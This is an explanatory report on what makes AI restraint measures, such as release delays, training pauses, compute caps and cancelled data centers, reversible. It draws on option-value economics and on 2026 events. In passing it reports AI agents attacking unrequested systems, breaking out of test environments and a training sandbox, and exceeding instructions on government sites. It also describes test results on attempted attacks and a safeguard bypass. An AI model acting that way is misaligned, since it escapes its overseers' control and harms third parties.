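# What makes an AI restraint measure reversible or irreversible

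## What is AI restraint, and why does it matter whether it can be undone?

AI restraint is a deliberate decision by a developer or a government to do less in artificial intelligence than it could, or to do it more slowly. A company that finishes a new model and keeps it off the market for three months is practising restraint, and so is a government that bars its own companies from training models above a certain size. A company that slows down because it has run out of chips or money is not practising restraint, since it has no choice.

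Most of the debate about AI restraint concerns the frontier, meaning the most capable AI models at a given time. A few American companies, chiefly Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, set it. Supporters of slowing these companies down mostly argue that methods for understanding and controlling AI need time to catch up with what it can do. Opponents mostly argue that somebody else, usually China, will keep going anyway. Both sides tend to treat slowing down as a single act, though some ways of slowing down are much harder to reverse than others. A company can release a delayed model within days of changing its mind, but if it has given up a data center or its place in the queue for chips, it may wait years for another.

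### How a developer makes and sells a frontier model

AI development has several stages, which use up different resources. In the first, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a periodic review of AI research, developers and data workers collect a huge number of examples from across the internet, then filter out duplicates and harmful material. This can take a lot of labour.

Pretraining comes next. The model at this point is a huge array of adjustable numbers, called weights. Software feeds it billions or trillions of examples and adjusts the weights whenever the model makes a mistake. A pretraining run uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. A current AI chip, with its share of cooling and networking, draws more than a kilowatt, so a run on 100,000 chips needs well over 100 megawatts, roughly what 100,000 American homes use. The chips,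 data centers and electricity are together called compute, which some developers own and others rent.

Pretraining produces a base model, which has learned a great deal but is not yet much use as an assistant. Researchers judge it by its loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic and its chief science officer, points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that loss gives no information about the second stage of training. This stage is largely reinforcement learning, in which developers reward the model for good outputs and penalise it for bad ones until it can write code, solve science problems and behave as a helpful assistant. Developers train a little, test, and train again until the model meets their specifications. This takes less compute than pretraining. It also takes a great deal of skilled labour, though artificially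 generated training data has begun to reduce the amount needed. Over 2025 a growing share of the improvement in AI came from this stage, and from letting models compute for longer before they answer.

The developer then releases the model by combining it with a chat interface, content filters and other software, and selling access through an app or a programming interface that other companies build on. Some developers also publish the weights for anyone to download, and nobody can take them back once copies have spread. A developer can also use a model internally without selling access to it. Answering customers uses compute, often on chips that could have trained the next model.

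The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the price of building a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars, which is small beside a frontier company's total spending on compute. Josh You's analysis for the research group Epoch AI, *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. That spending also covers experiments and running models for customers. A company that abandons one training run therefore gives up a fairly small part of its spending, while one that shrinks its stock of compute limits nearly everything it does.

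### The main kinds of restraint

A developer can hold back at any point in this process, and a government can require it to by law. The main ways of doing so are:

- Delaying a release. The company has a finished model and keeps it from customers while it tests further or builds better safeguards. It may go on using the model internally, even to help develop the next one, in which case the delay hurts its income more than its research.
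- Pausing or capping a training run. A pause stops the run or puts off its start, while a cap lets work continue up to a ceiling. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed ceilings of this sort. As Kaplan describes the idea, companies would each adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and would not cross a limit until they had become good enough at understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. A limit on loss alone would leave a developer free to push reinforcement learning as hard as it liked.
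- Slowing the use of AI to build better AI. Models already do part of the work of creating their successors, and researchers call the resulting loop recursive self-improvement. A company could limit how much of its research it hands over to models, or how much compute they get for it. Outsiders would find this hard to check, much harder than checking whether a building site is empty.
- Building fewer data centers. The company cancels, shrinks or postpones sites. It feels the effect late, because the sites under construction now supply the compute of later years.
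- Buying fewer chips. Standing still is enough to count here. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that new AI computing capacity doubles every nine months. A buyer whose orders stay level will therefore take half its former share of the new capacity after nine months and a quarter after eighteen.
- Leaving a market. The company stops selling to a country or an industry, or for a particular use. Research can go on much as before, with less income to pay for it.

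A company can combine these, and some lead to others. For example, a company that builds fewer data centers will eventually train smaller models too, whether or not it meant to.

### The calls to slow down in 2026

In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies, including the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, signed a statement called *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing down, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet. They said the effort was needed because every company and country is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" the automation of AI research.

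The heads of the companies followed in September. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei (2026), who runs Anthropic, wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build the next generation of AI. He was also alarmed by an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents (AI programs that act on their own over many steps) attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. He specified that pacing does not mean halting training. The leaders of OpenAI, Google and xAI agreed with him within twenty-four hours, according to Connor Martin's *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, for the Council on Foreign Relations. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta did not, according to ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026).

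President Trump rejected a slowdown two days after Amodei's essay, telling reporters that whoever wins with AI wins, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, argued that a moratorium would cost the United States its competitive edge over China. Amodei addressed this kind of worry when he discussed a possible "speed limit" on self-improving AI that rival countries would both accept. He argued that going from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" gives up relatively little strategic advantage. That may be right if both sides keep to the limit, but it doesn't answer Johnson's case, in which one of them doesn't. The Chinese experts whom Qi (2026) interviewed for the state-run *Global Times*, in *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict*, saw little difference between the American camps and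 regarded both positions as ways of containing China.

Debate had moved on to specific limits by the end of November. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, by Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, argued for continuing to build smarter AI while limiting how much more capable than people superintelligence (AI well beyond human ability) becomes. As Constantin (2026) summarises it in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, the companies would agree on the limits and put safeguards in place before each step up. In an article of 4 December replying to Pachocki's version of this proposal, Kaplan was still weighing what the companies should measure.

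### Going first, and going together

Restraint is unilateral when a party holds back whatever its rivals do. It is reciprocal when the party holds back because they do too, or on condition that they will. Amodei's plan contains both. Anthropic has committed on its own to giving outside evaluators ongoing access, much like an employee's, so that they can check its safety practices. Common limits on the rate of progress would need the other companies in democratic countries, and probably their governments, since some kinds of coordination between competitors are legally difficult. Global limits would need authoritarian governments as well. (The part that Anthropic committed to alone is the part that doesn't by itself slow anything down.)

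The same measure can be reciprocal at one level and unilateral at another. If the United States capped training runs by law, the cap would bind every American company, but the country would still be acting alone with respect to China.

Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes on this in a personal capacity, further divides unilateral restraint into two kinds. A developer that is ahead can use its lead to do safety work while staying in front, for as long as the lead lasts, which Carlsmith calls burning a lead. Or it can drop out of the race, slowing down knowing that it will fall behind, perhaps because it refuses to run the risk itself even if others will.

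Martin thinks the companies see their position as a kind of prisoner's dilemma, in which neither wants to slow down without some assurance that the other won't take advantage. But assurance would be useless in a true prisoner's dilemma, because each side does better by racing whatever the other does. Martin's description is closer to a stag hunt, which Carlsmith thinks AI competition may be. In a stag hunt, each side wants to cooperate if the others will. Hunters who all stay at their posts catch a stag, but a hunter who suspects that the others will leave does better to go and catch a hare.

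Carlsmith gives some purely illustrative numbers for two countries. If your country rushes to superintelligence and gets there first, the chance of human extinction is 50%. If the rival gets there first it is 60%. If neither rushes it is 10%. Suppose also that a country that rushes does get there first. When the rival is holding back, you cut the risk by 40 points by holding back too. When the rival is rushing, holding back costs you 10 points. So what matters is the probability, p, that the rival will follow your example. Going first is worth it if

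p × 40 > (1 − p) × 10,

which works out at p above 20%.

If the restraint is reversible, your country can start again when it sees that the rival has not followed. If it can recover half of what it lost, its loss falls from 10 to 5 and the threshold falls to about 11%. If it could recover everything at once, any chance that the rival would follow would be enough to justify restraint. Reversibility matters so much to whoever moves first because the more of its position it can recover, the less it has to trust the other side.

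This calculation counts only extinction. A government that also cares which country shapes the world afterwards will consider falling behind worse, and so will need a higher p to justify restraint. The calculation also treats p as fixed, but a rival may be less impressed by a restraint that is easy to abandon. Carlsmith warns that some players may not believe in the danger at all, and will then rush ahead whatever anyone else does. Garekar (2026), in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, reports that Trump and his allies dismiss the companies' fears as overblown or self-serving. Against a rival who thinks like that, p is close to zero, and only a restraint that could be undone with almost no loss would be worth trying alone.

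Restraint also costs a company money, even before any rival gains ground. Altman has said that safety measures such as monitoring have significant costs, and that pacing will be well worth them. Martin notes that AI stocks fell in the week of the September announcements, and that Anthropic and OpenAI are both preparing to sell shares to the public at valuations above a trillion dollars (OpenAI has postponed its sale, citing safety). Investors have less reason to sell if they can see how a company would return to full speed.

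Besides a rival's behaviour, another reason to want restraint to be reversible is that it is usually a response to uncertainty, which may clear. Amodei believes that even an extra year or two spent on making AI systems reliably do what people intend could greatly reduce the danger. If that work succeeds, the reason for going slowly weakens. Carlsmith supports being able to slow down, but expects that further evidence about the risks could tip the balance against particular ways of slowing down.

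A developer that drops out of the AI race has accepted that it will fall behind, and may never want its old position back. The company heads who called for pacing in September were not offering to drop out. Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing would gain time without sacrificing commercial advantage or the American lead.

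## What does it mean for a restraint measure to be reversible?

Calling a restraint measure reversible can mean three things: that somebody can revoke the decision, that the activity can return to its old level, or that the restrained party can regain its position relative to its rivals. People often mean something weaker than the third, such as that the government can repeal the law or that the company still has its chips. But the third affects whether restraint is worthwhile. With Carlsmith's illustrative numbers, a country that can win back half of the relative position it loses by holding back needs only about an 11% chance that its rival will follow, instead of 20%, for restraint to be worthwhile.

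Suppose a developer is four months ahead of its closest rival. It stops training new models for ten months, then changes its mind. It can revoke the decision in one meeting, and because its chips and staff are still in place, training is back at its old pace a month later. But the rival caught up in the fourth month and kept going, so it is now seven months ahead. If the two then advance at the same speed, that gap is permanent. The rival would be less far ahead if it had been relying on the leader's methods, because it would have slowed down once there was nothing new to copy. For the first four months the developer was burning its lead, in Carlsmith's phrase, but after that it had dropped out of the race, perhaps without deciding to.

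A restraint measure can be hard to undo without changing the participants' positions relative to each other. If two companies agree to cancel their next data centers, neither can reach its planned level of compute for years, but neither has lost ground to the other, though both have fallen behind any company that stayed out of the agreement.

### How to compare one measure with another

Experts on nuclear disarmament have also worked on this problem, but they want measures that nobody can undo. Cliff, Elbahtimy and Persbo (2011), in *Irreversibility in Nuclear Disarmament*, concluded that disarmament is never strictly irreversible, because a country with the will and the resources can always rearm. They therefore treated irreversibility as a scale of how costly and difficult a reversal would be. Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, describes a low end, where a country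 has taken its warheads apart but kept the components and everything else, and a high end, where it has given up its weapons and all its means of making them. A developer that pauses a training run but keeps its chips, data and staff is like the country at the low end.

"Costly and difficult" is still too vague to compare a delayed release with a lost grid connection. Two more specific measures are restart time, the time from the decision to resume until the activity is back at its former level, and restart cost, which can include hiring, new permits or a higher price for the same chips. A company that regains its old computing capacity has fully restarted by this definition, but its rivals may have grown several times larger in the meantime.

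That shortfall is part of the permanent loss, which is whatever the restrained party still lacks after the activity has fully restarted. The permanent loss may also include money, such as a forfeited deposit, or something that now belongs to someone else, such as a place in a supplier's queue.

Reversibility also depends on who controls the restart. Ritchie analyses the reversal of disarmament in terms of a state's capacity and intent. A company can have both the capacity and intent to restart and still have to wait for a supplier with no chips to spare, a regulator that has to lift an order, or a rival that has taken over the company's reserved share of a supplier's output.

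Finally, the loss grows with the length of the restraint, but not always at a steady rate. Delaying a release loses sales roughly in proportion to the delay. Postponing a data center may cause no loss for months, then a large one when the utility gives its power connection to another customer. If AI is speeding up AI research, each month of slower research may lose more progress than the last. Customer losses may instead slow over time, because those most ready to switch leave first, and some may never return.

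The table applies these questions to six measures, assuming a company acts alone. The entries are based on how each activity works, and later evidence may change them.

| Measure (provisional entries) | Restart time | Cost of restarting | Permanent loss | Who controls the restart | How the loss grows |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delaying a release | Days to weeks | Low | Missed sales, some customers | The developer, or a regulator that ordered the delay | In step with the delay |
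| Pausing a training run | Days to weeks, if chips and staff are still there | Low | Months of progress | The developer | In step with the pause, or faster if rivals speed up |
| Slowing the use of AI in AI research | Days | Low | Advances that would have led to others | The developer | Faster and faster |
| Cancelling a data center | Years | High | The site, the power connection, deposits | Utilities, local government, builders | In jumps, as others take over the site and power |
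| Giving up a chip order | Months to years | Moderate to high | A place in the queue, a share of world compute | The supplier, and rivals who took the allocation | In a jump when the supplier resells, then steadily |
| Leaving a market | Weeks to reopen, perhaps years to regain sales | Moderate | Customers who switched for good | Customers and local regulators | Fast at first, then more slowly |

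Measures that allow a quick restart leave the developer with its chips, buildings and staff. This is one reason it matters what a restrained company does with them in the meantime. The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, proposed in 2026 that pacing should mean moving compute and talent out of the riskiest automated AI research and into serving customers, building applications or making further automation safer. A company that did this could later move the compute and talent back. IFP contrasts this with a ban on data centers, which would slow AI research but also rule out other uses of the compute the data centers would have provided.

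### Model weights: withheld, deleted or published

Withholding the weights of a finished model is about the most reversible thing a developer can do, because the files stay in storage and the developer can switch the service on whenever it likes, unless someone else controls that decision. On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the only way to comply immediately was to disable both models for every customer. The government's letter didn't detail the security concern, but Anthropic understood it to involve a way of bypassing Fable's safeguards.

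The Commerce Department later lifted the controls, and access began to return on 1 July, according to *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* (Stanciuc, 2026). The models were offline for 19 days, even though Anthropic had the weights and chips and wanted to restart them. The service that resumed was not exactly the same. Anthropic restored access gradually and added a classifier (an automatic filter) to block attempts to exploit software flaws, according to *Anthropic Redeploys Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5* (Kanchwala, 2026).

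Withheld weights lose value as rivals release better models. Theft could also end the withholding, and IFP wants the US government to develop security guidelines to prevent such theft.

Deleting the weights is different, because nobody can revoke the decision once the last copy is gone. But the developer can still resume the activity by training another model, since it has the training data, the code and the people who used them. New Paradigms Forum's *Critiquing the “Irreversibility” of Nuclear Disarmament* similarly argues that a country that has built nuclear weapons from scratch could do it again much more easily. Training a leading system again would cost hundreds of millions of dollars, and more if the team had broken up. Ritchie counts the erosion of tacit knowledge (know-how that people have never written down) among the things that make disarmament hard to undo.

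The retrained model would be similar to the old one but not identical. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a guide to environmental decisions, similarly describes how a new forest may look just like the one that farmers cleared but will have a different ecology. A near-copy may satisfy a company that sells a chatbot, but it would not satisfy a researcher who wanted to know why the deleted model behaved as it did. Sunstein (2008), in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, puts this kind of loss in its own category. Sunstein argues that when people call the loss of a species irreversible, they mean that the species was distinctive and that nothing else, including money, is the same sort of thing.

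A developer that withholds a model's weights can publish them later, but it can't undo publication, because copies on other people's machines keep working even if it removes the files from its own site. The essay *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments* suggests judging reversibility partly by whether an effect would fade if people stopped sustaining it, and partly by whether they could undo it if they tried. Some effects of publication do fade, since better models soon take most of the old one's users. The old model's usefulness to criminals probably fades more slowly, because a model that can find a flaw in old software can still find it after better models appear.

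### Option value

This difference between withholding and publishing illustrates what economists call option value, the value of keeping a choice open until more is known. The idea comes from environmental economics. In 1974 Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher considered whether to open a virgin redwood forest to logging. Nobody yet knows how much the forest will be worth if left standing, and felling it is practically irreversible. If the authorities leave it alone this year, they can still fell it next year, when they will know more. An ordinary comparison of expected benefits leaves out the value of waiting. According to Sunstein, Arrow and Fisher therefore argued that the expected benefits of an irreversible decision should be reduced to account for the options it destroys. Claude Henry published a similar result the same year.

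Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, sets out the calculation. For a choice between building something and not building it, it comes to this:

option value = E[max(build, don't build)] − max(E[build], E[don't build])

Here E means the average over everything that might happen, weighted by probability. The part before the minus sign is your average result if you learn the facts before picking the better option, and the part after it is your average result if you pick now, knowing only the averages. The difference is never negative, because someone who has learned the facts can always ignore them and choose as they would have without them.

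Suppose a company could build a much more powerful AI system. With probability 0.9 it turns out well and is worth 100. With probability 0.1 it turns out badly and does 500 worth of damage, which nobody can undo. Building now is worth, on average,

0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 500 = 40.

This beats never building, which is worth nothing. Now suppose that the company can wait until it knows which case holds. It will build in the good case and get 100. In the bad case it won't build, and will get nothing. If waiting causes a permanent loss of c, then waiting is worth

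0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 0 − c = 90 − c.

Waiting is better when 90 − c is more than 40, so when c is below 50. Fisher's formula gives the same number, since 90 − 40 = 50, and it equals the average damage that the company avoids by waiting, 0.1 × 500. (This assumes that the company loses c in both cases. If it loses c only when it goes on to build, the threshold rises to about 56.)

Economists use "option value" in two ways, which Traeger (2014) distinguishes in *On option values in environmental and resource economics*. It can mean the value of learning to somebody who has kept the option open, which is 50 here, or the net value of keeping the option open, which is 50 − c. A company considering restraint needs the net value.

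### Is restraint the cautious choice?

Advocates of restraint can argue that going slowly is the cautious choice, because a company that has held back can go ahead later, while one that has gone ahead may not be able to go back. If a company could fully undo its restraint, waiting to learn the facts would cost nothing and would be the better choice however small the chance of disaster. But the cost depends on the measure. Suppose delaying a release costs the company 10, cancelling a data center costs it 60, and either would give it time to learn the facts. If that time is worth more than 10 but less than 60, the company should delay the release and keep the data center, even though the danger and the odds are the same in both cases.

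It also depends on how long the company waits. If each month costs 4, the company can wait at most twelve months for an answer.

People who agree about c may still disagree about whether to wait, because they estimate the danger differently. Someone who puts the chance of the bad case at 1% gets a threshold of 5 instead of 50, and would not even delay the release. The threshold also falls if the damage is easier to contain than the example assumes. If the company could switch the system off in time to limit the damage to 100, building now would be worth 80, and waiting would be worthwhile only if c were below 10. So the argument for restraint depends on building being hard to undo as well as on restraint being easy to undo.

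Economists have studied this problem in climate policy. Pindyck (1998), in *Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy*, points out that cutting emissions has unrecoverable costs, such as new machinery, which is a reason to wait. But emissions also do lasting damage, which is a reason to act early. The economist Charles Sims notes that the reason to wait is often stronger, though he re-examines this for damage with a tipping point. That qualification may matter for AI, since Carlsmith's bad case is human extinction.

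Carlsmith worries that unwise AI restraint could cede ground to authoritarian regimes. This harm could be lasting, because the regimes might not give the ground back. Carlsmith also worries about an overhang, in which progress builds up during a slowdown and then reaches a society that has had no time to adapt. In that case the harm would come from undoing the restraint too fast, so a short restart time, though good for the company's competitive position, isn't always good for everyone else.

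### Two objections to the whole idea

One objection is that every large change is partly irreversible, so calling a change irreversible is uninformative. Sunstein accepts that the premise is literally true. Time runs one way, so a couple who divorce will still have been married, and an oil project that starts five years late has lost five years. On this view, option value would be a reason to delay anything important, and in the eighteenth century it would have been a reason to put off the Industrial Revolution.

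Sunstein replies that people who worry about irreversible harm mean something narrower, a large and lasting change for the worse, and that even this is a matter of degree. For AI restraint, the useful question is how much is still missing after work restarts. A month's pause always loses the month, but it may or may not lose the lead as well. Delaying the Industrial Revolution would have meant more decades of poverty for most people, and it is hard to see what anybody would have learned in 1780 by waiting. In the terms of the example, c was enormous and the benefit of waiting was almost zero.

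The other objection is that waiting may reveal little about AI either. Fisher is clear that the option to postpone has value only because the decision maker learns something in the meantime. The OECD chapter agrees that if nothing can reduce the ignorance, delay gains nothing. Suppose, then, that waiting reveals the truth with probability q, and that otherwise the company knows no more than before and builds anyway. Waiting is then worth

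q × 90 + (1 − q) × 40 − c = 40 + 50q − c,

so it wins only if c is below 50q. With a one-in-five chance of learning the truth, the threshold falls from 50 to 10.

This objection is much stronger against some measures than others. A developer that delays a release has a finished model to test, and can learn a lot about it in a few months. Cancelling a data center doesn't directly produce any knowledge; it only gives people more time, which they have to use well. It also causes a larger permanent loss than delaying a release.

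But learning the facts isn't the only thing that can make waiting worthwhile. *Adding important nuances* points out that delay can also pay if the action itself becomes better in the meantime. Suppose that the company never finds out which case holds, but that safety research during the wait cuts the chance of the bad case from 10% to 2%. Building later is then worth

0.98 × 100 − 0.02 × 500 − c = 88 − c,

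and waiting wins if c is below 48, almost the same threshold as with perfect knowledge. Amodei's case for an extra year or two is largely of this kind. It depends on whether safety research would in fact cut the danger that much, which is a question about the research and not about reversibility.

According to the OECD chapter, writers on finance argue that the value of an option can be large, but estimates for environmental decisions are much harder to find. The chapter cites a study of tropical forest in Costa Rica in which uncertainty justified more conservation but mattered much less than getting the ordinary valuations right. It also cites a survey of 158 people about cleaning up a lake in Iowa. Their answers implied that the chance to learn more over a year was worth over 75% of what they would pay for the improvement. For AI, even the ordinary valuations, the 500 and the 0.1, are disputed.

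## How quickly can a paused release or training run be resumed?

An AI company can switch a finished model back on, or continue an interrupted training run, within hours or days of deciding to. But the main pauses of 2026 lasted from two weeks to six weeks or more, because a government or the company wanted something fixed first.

### What a restart involves

A company can bring back a model it has withdrawn from sale by copying the stored weights onto enough chips to serve customers, checking that the service works, and reopening access, often in stages so that a rush of users doesn't overwhelm it. Freeing the chips may be the slowest part, since the company will have reassigned them to other models.

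Developers design training runs to survive interruptions, because all the chips in a run have to work in step and, with so many of them, some are bound to fail. They regularly save a checkpoint, which holds everything needed to continue the run, including the weights, the run's place in the training data and, with the usual methods, two running averages for each weight that help set the size of its next adjustment. After a breakdown, engineers load the last checkpoint and continue from there.

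An unplanned stop wastes the work done since the last checkpoint, which on average is half the time between saves. If a run on 100,000 chips saves every hour, a breakdown wastes about half an hour, or 50,000 chip-hours. A planned pause wastes almost nothing, because the engineers can save a checkpoint just before stopping the run.

Reinforcement learning is harder to restart than pretraining. The model learns by doing things, such as writing and running programs, so the developer also has to restore the computer systems it works in. If those systems were the reason for the pause, the developer has to repair them first.

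Checkpoints also go out of date. If researchers find a much better training method during a long pause, starting a new run may be better than finishing the old one, in which case most of the compute used for the checkpoint is lost. This matters little for a two-week pause but probably matters a great deal for a year-long one.

A company can use its chips for other work during a pause. During OpenAI's pause in August, Sam Altman told TIME that the company had moved a significant amount of compute, as well as researchers, to alignment research and monitoring, according to the newsletter The Deep View. Spare chips can also serve customers. In September, demand for a new OpenAI model, GPT-6 Astra, was so heavy that the company stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan (Siddiqui, 2026, *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*). OpenAI did this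 because it was short of chips, not as a restraint measure. A company can take chips back from its own safety researchers in a day, but getting them back from customers with long contracts would take longer.

### The release that the US government stopped

A paused release can restart quickly once the company has permission. An order of 12 June took Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline for 19 days. Anthropic spent about 18 of those days waiting for the government, which announced on 30 June that it was lifting the controls, and only about one restarting the service.

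SiliconANGLE's *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models* (2026) reports that, according to White House adviser David Sacks, officials first asked Anthropic's Dario Amodei to patch Fable 5 or withdraw it, and he declined. Anthropic considered the flaw minor and said that rival models had it too.

The government also relaxed the order in steps. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, reports that the government let Anthropic supply Mythos to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies in the week before it lifted the controls. Anthropic had launched the models in a similar sequence, first giving Mythos to selected users and later selling Fable, which has more safety filters, to everyone. In Bove's view, the return of both models put the market back where it had been before the order.

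Anthropic's own position did change, though. It promised to give federal authorities its frontier models before release so they could look for weaknesses, and to assign research teams to the government's concerns. It presented this as a collaboration that might become a template for the industry. But a review before every launch could delay every launch, long after the 19 days are over.

### OpenAI's pauses

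In July, OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and into other companies' systems, including the AI company Hugging Face's. OpenAI responded with overlapping pauses, which it describes in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It immediately stopped running its frontier models in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet. It restored a restricted way of running code fairly quickly, then decided workload by workload what could resume. It also halted reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release.

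OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement-learning run stayed on hold after the two weeks ended, while the company trained at a smaller scale and checked its safeguards. OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). The first halt came in July, so the large run probably waited at least four weeks. Some smaller experimental runs were still on hold on 1 September.

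Reloading a checkpoint was a trivial part of resuming work. OpenAI also had to isolate the systems that run model-written code, cut riskier work off from the internet and extend its monitoring. It moved safety and alignment work to the new systems first, so that research on the problem could resume before research on more capable models.

The release of Astra slipped in the same weeks. On 7 August OpenAI concluded that the model might have reached the "Critical" level of cyberattack ability in its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on dangerous capabilities. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) explains that the policy had committed OpenAI to pausing development at this level. Astra was on sale by 11 September, within five weeks. It is unclear how much of that time was delay, because OpenAI's original release date was unclear, according to Axios' *OpenAI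 slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

OpenAI reported better safeguards by the end of the pause. In its tests, Astra refused 91.5% of attempts to trick it into giving forbidden hacking help, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Another test gave models a task that was too hard and an opportunity to attack nearby systems. Sol attempted an attack in 56% of cases, and Astra never did. OpenAI credits several long-running research projects for the improvement in alignment, so a pause of a few weeks can't account for all of it.

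The pause also led to a lasting increase in compute use. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring uses roughly 20% as much compute as the inference it monitors, which is the process of models producing output. If inference accounts for half of the compute in a reinforcement-learning run, monitoring adds 10% to the run's total, and the run takes 10% longer on the same chips. By the strict definition of restart time, the run returns to its former level only when the company has added chips or reduced the compute that monitoring uses.

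OpenAI has also made very short pauses part of its routine. If its monitoring system raises the most serious kind of alert, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. According to Fortune (2026), Anthropic has built a similar tool that automatically ends the task and alerts a human. If a training run saves checkpoints often, stopping it for an hour or two sets it back little more than a hardware fault would.

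On 25 September OpenAI paused again, this time halting the training of its latest models. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that hours earlier the company had disclosed that it was reviewing cases from the summer in which its agents had gone beyond their instructions on government websites. In November, Altman and Greg Brockman linked the pause to an agent that had escaped a training sandbox, as Constantin reports. OpenAI set no date for resuming. It said it would resume only when confident that it had additional safeguards, and that it expected to have to pause again.

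Three days later, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* that the company had also dropped the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which fell short of its standards in alignment tests. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November instead of bringing back the shelved model, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #195*. Customers therefore waited perhaps a month or two longer for an improved model. OpenAI kept most of its work if it made GPT-6.2 by training GPT-6.1 further, but if it went back to an earlier checkpoint, it lost everything done after that point.

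### Anthropic's postponed run

Anthropic delayed a training run that hadn't started. On 30 November Amodei announced that pretraining of Anthropic's next generation of models would move from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, according to *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026). Anthropic wants the time to protect the next model's weights better and improve its alignment, and has moved staff from capability research to help. If Anthropic isn't satisfied by January, it will wait longer.

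Amodei stressed that no incident forced Anthropic to delay model training, according to *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026). No standing promise seems to have forced the delay either. Anthropic had committed to pausing training if its models' capabilities outran its ability to control them, but it rolled back that commitment in February. When OpenAI announced its pause in August, Anthropic's position was that its own guardrails prevented the kind of behaviour that might require one, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Anthropic can therefore end the delay at its own discretion.

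Postponing a run is in one way easier to undo than interrupting it. There is no checkpoint to go out of date, and researchers can incorporate what they learn during the six weeks before the run starts. The model that Anthropic begins in January may be better than the one it would have begun in November, which would make up for part of the delay without any special effort.

Anthropic also adopted a rule that it will wait 14 days after it finishes training any model that advances the frontier before using that model in research aimed at improving future ones. Amodei called this an experiment, and the period may grow longer. At its present length it probably slows research only a little, because the previous model can keep helping in the meantime. If the new model would make research 30% faster than the old one does, Anthropic loses 30% of two weeks, or about four days of progress, each time.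 The same 14 days will cause a longer delay if models come to do most of the research and each is much better than the last. Anthropic could drop the rule overnight, but it could not recover the time already lost.

The third measure, Anthropic's pause on the general release of new frontier models, has no end date. It lasts until Anthropic improves the classifiers that look for dangerous requests, so the restart time depends on how long it takes to make them good enough. The pause has delayed some launches.

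### How a cap on training compute is lifted

A cap usually limits the number of arithmetic operations in any one training run. A company lifts its own cap by changing its policy, and a government lifts a legal one by changing the rule. A company that has kept its chips can start a larger run the day the cap is lifted.

After a cap on training compute is raised, a company still needs time to train a larger model. Suppose its chips perform a total of 10²⁰ operations a second and the cap is 10²⁶ operations per run. The longest permitted run then takes a million seconds, or just under 12 days. If the cap rises to 10²⁷, the longest run takes about 116 days on the same chips, followed by reinforcement learning and testing. Customers would therefore get the first larger model four months or more after the cap was raised. A company that had kept buying chips under the cap could train the model faster,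 but one that had stopped because it couldn't use more chips for training would have to wait for new ones.

How much a cap restrains anybody in the meantime depends on where progress comes from. In December 2026 Jared Kaplan wrote that algorithmic progress, meaning better methods that get more out of the same compute, has dominated the growth in model capabilities in recent years. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier, and public estimates have typically been too high. A cap of 10²⁶ would therefore have left most of those models alone. (Kaplan's figures cover one company, which has a stake in how any limits work, but it is also the only party that knows them.)

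A company under such a cap keeps improving its methods, so it falls behind less than one might expect and has less to recover afterwards. But lifting the cap can then cause a jump. Suppose methods become three times as efficient every year and the cap holds for two years. By the end, a run at the cap achieves what would have taken nine times as much compute at the start. If the cap then rises tenfold, the next model can gain more in one step than the company gained in the previous two years. Carlsmith worries about this overhang. Raising the cap in stages would soften the jump.

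Kaplan also called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. This is compatible with the figures, because researchers find better methods by running experiments, which use a great deal of compute outside the final training run. A cap on each training run would not limit those experiments, but a cap on all of a company's research compute would also slow the discovery of new methods and leave the company with more to catch up on once the cap was lifted.

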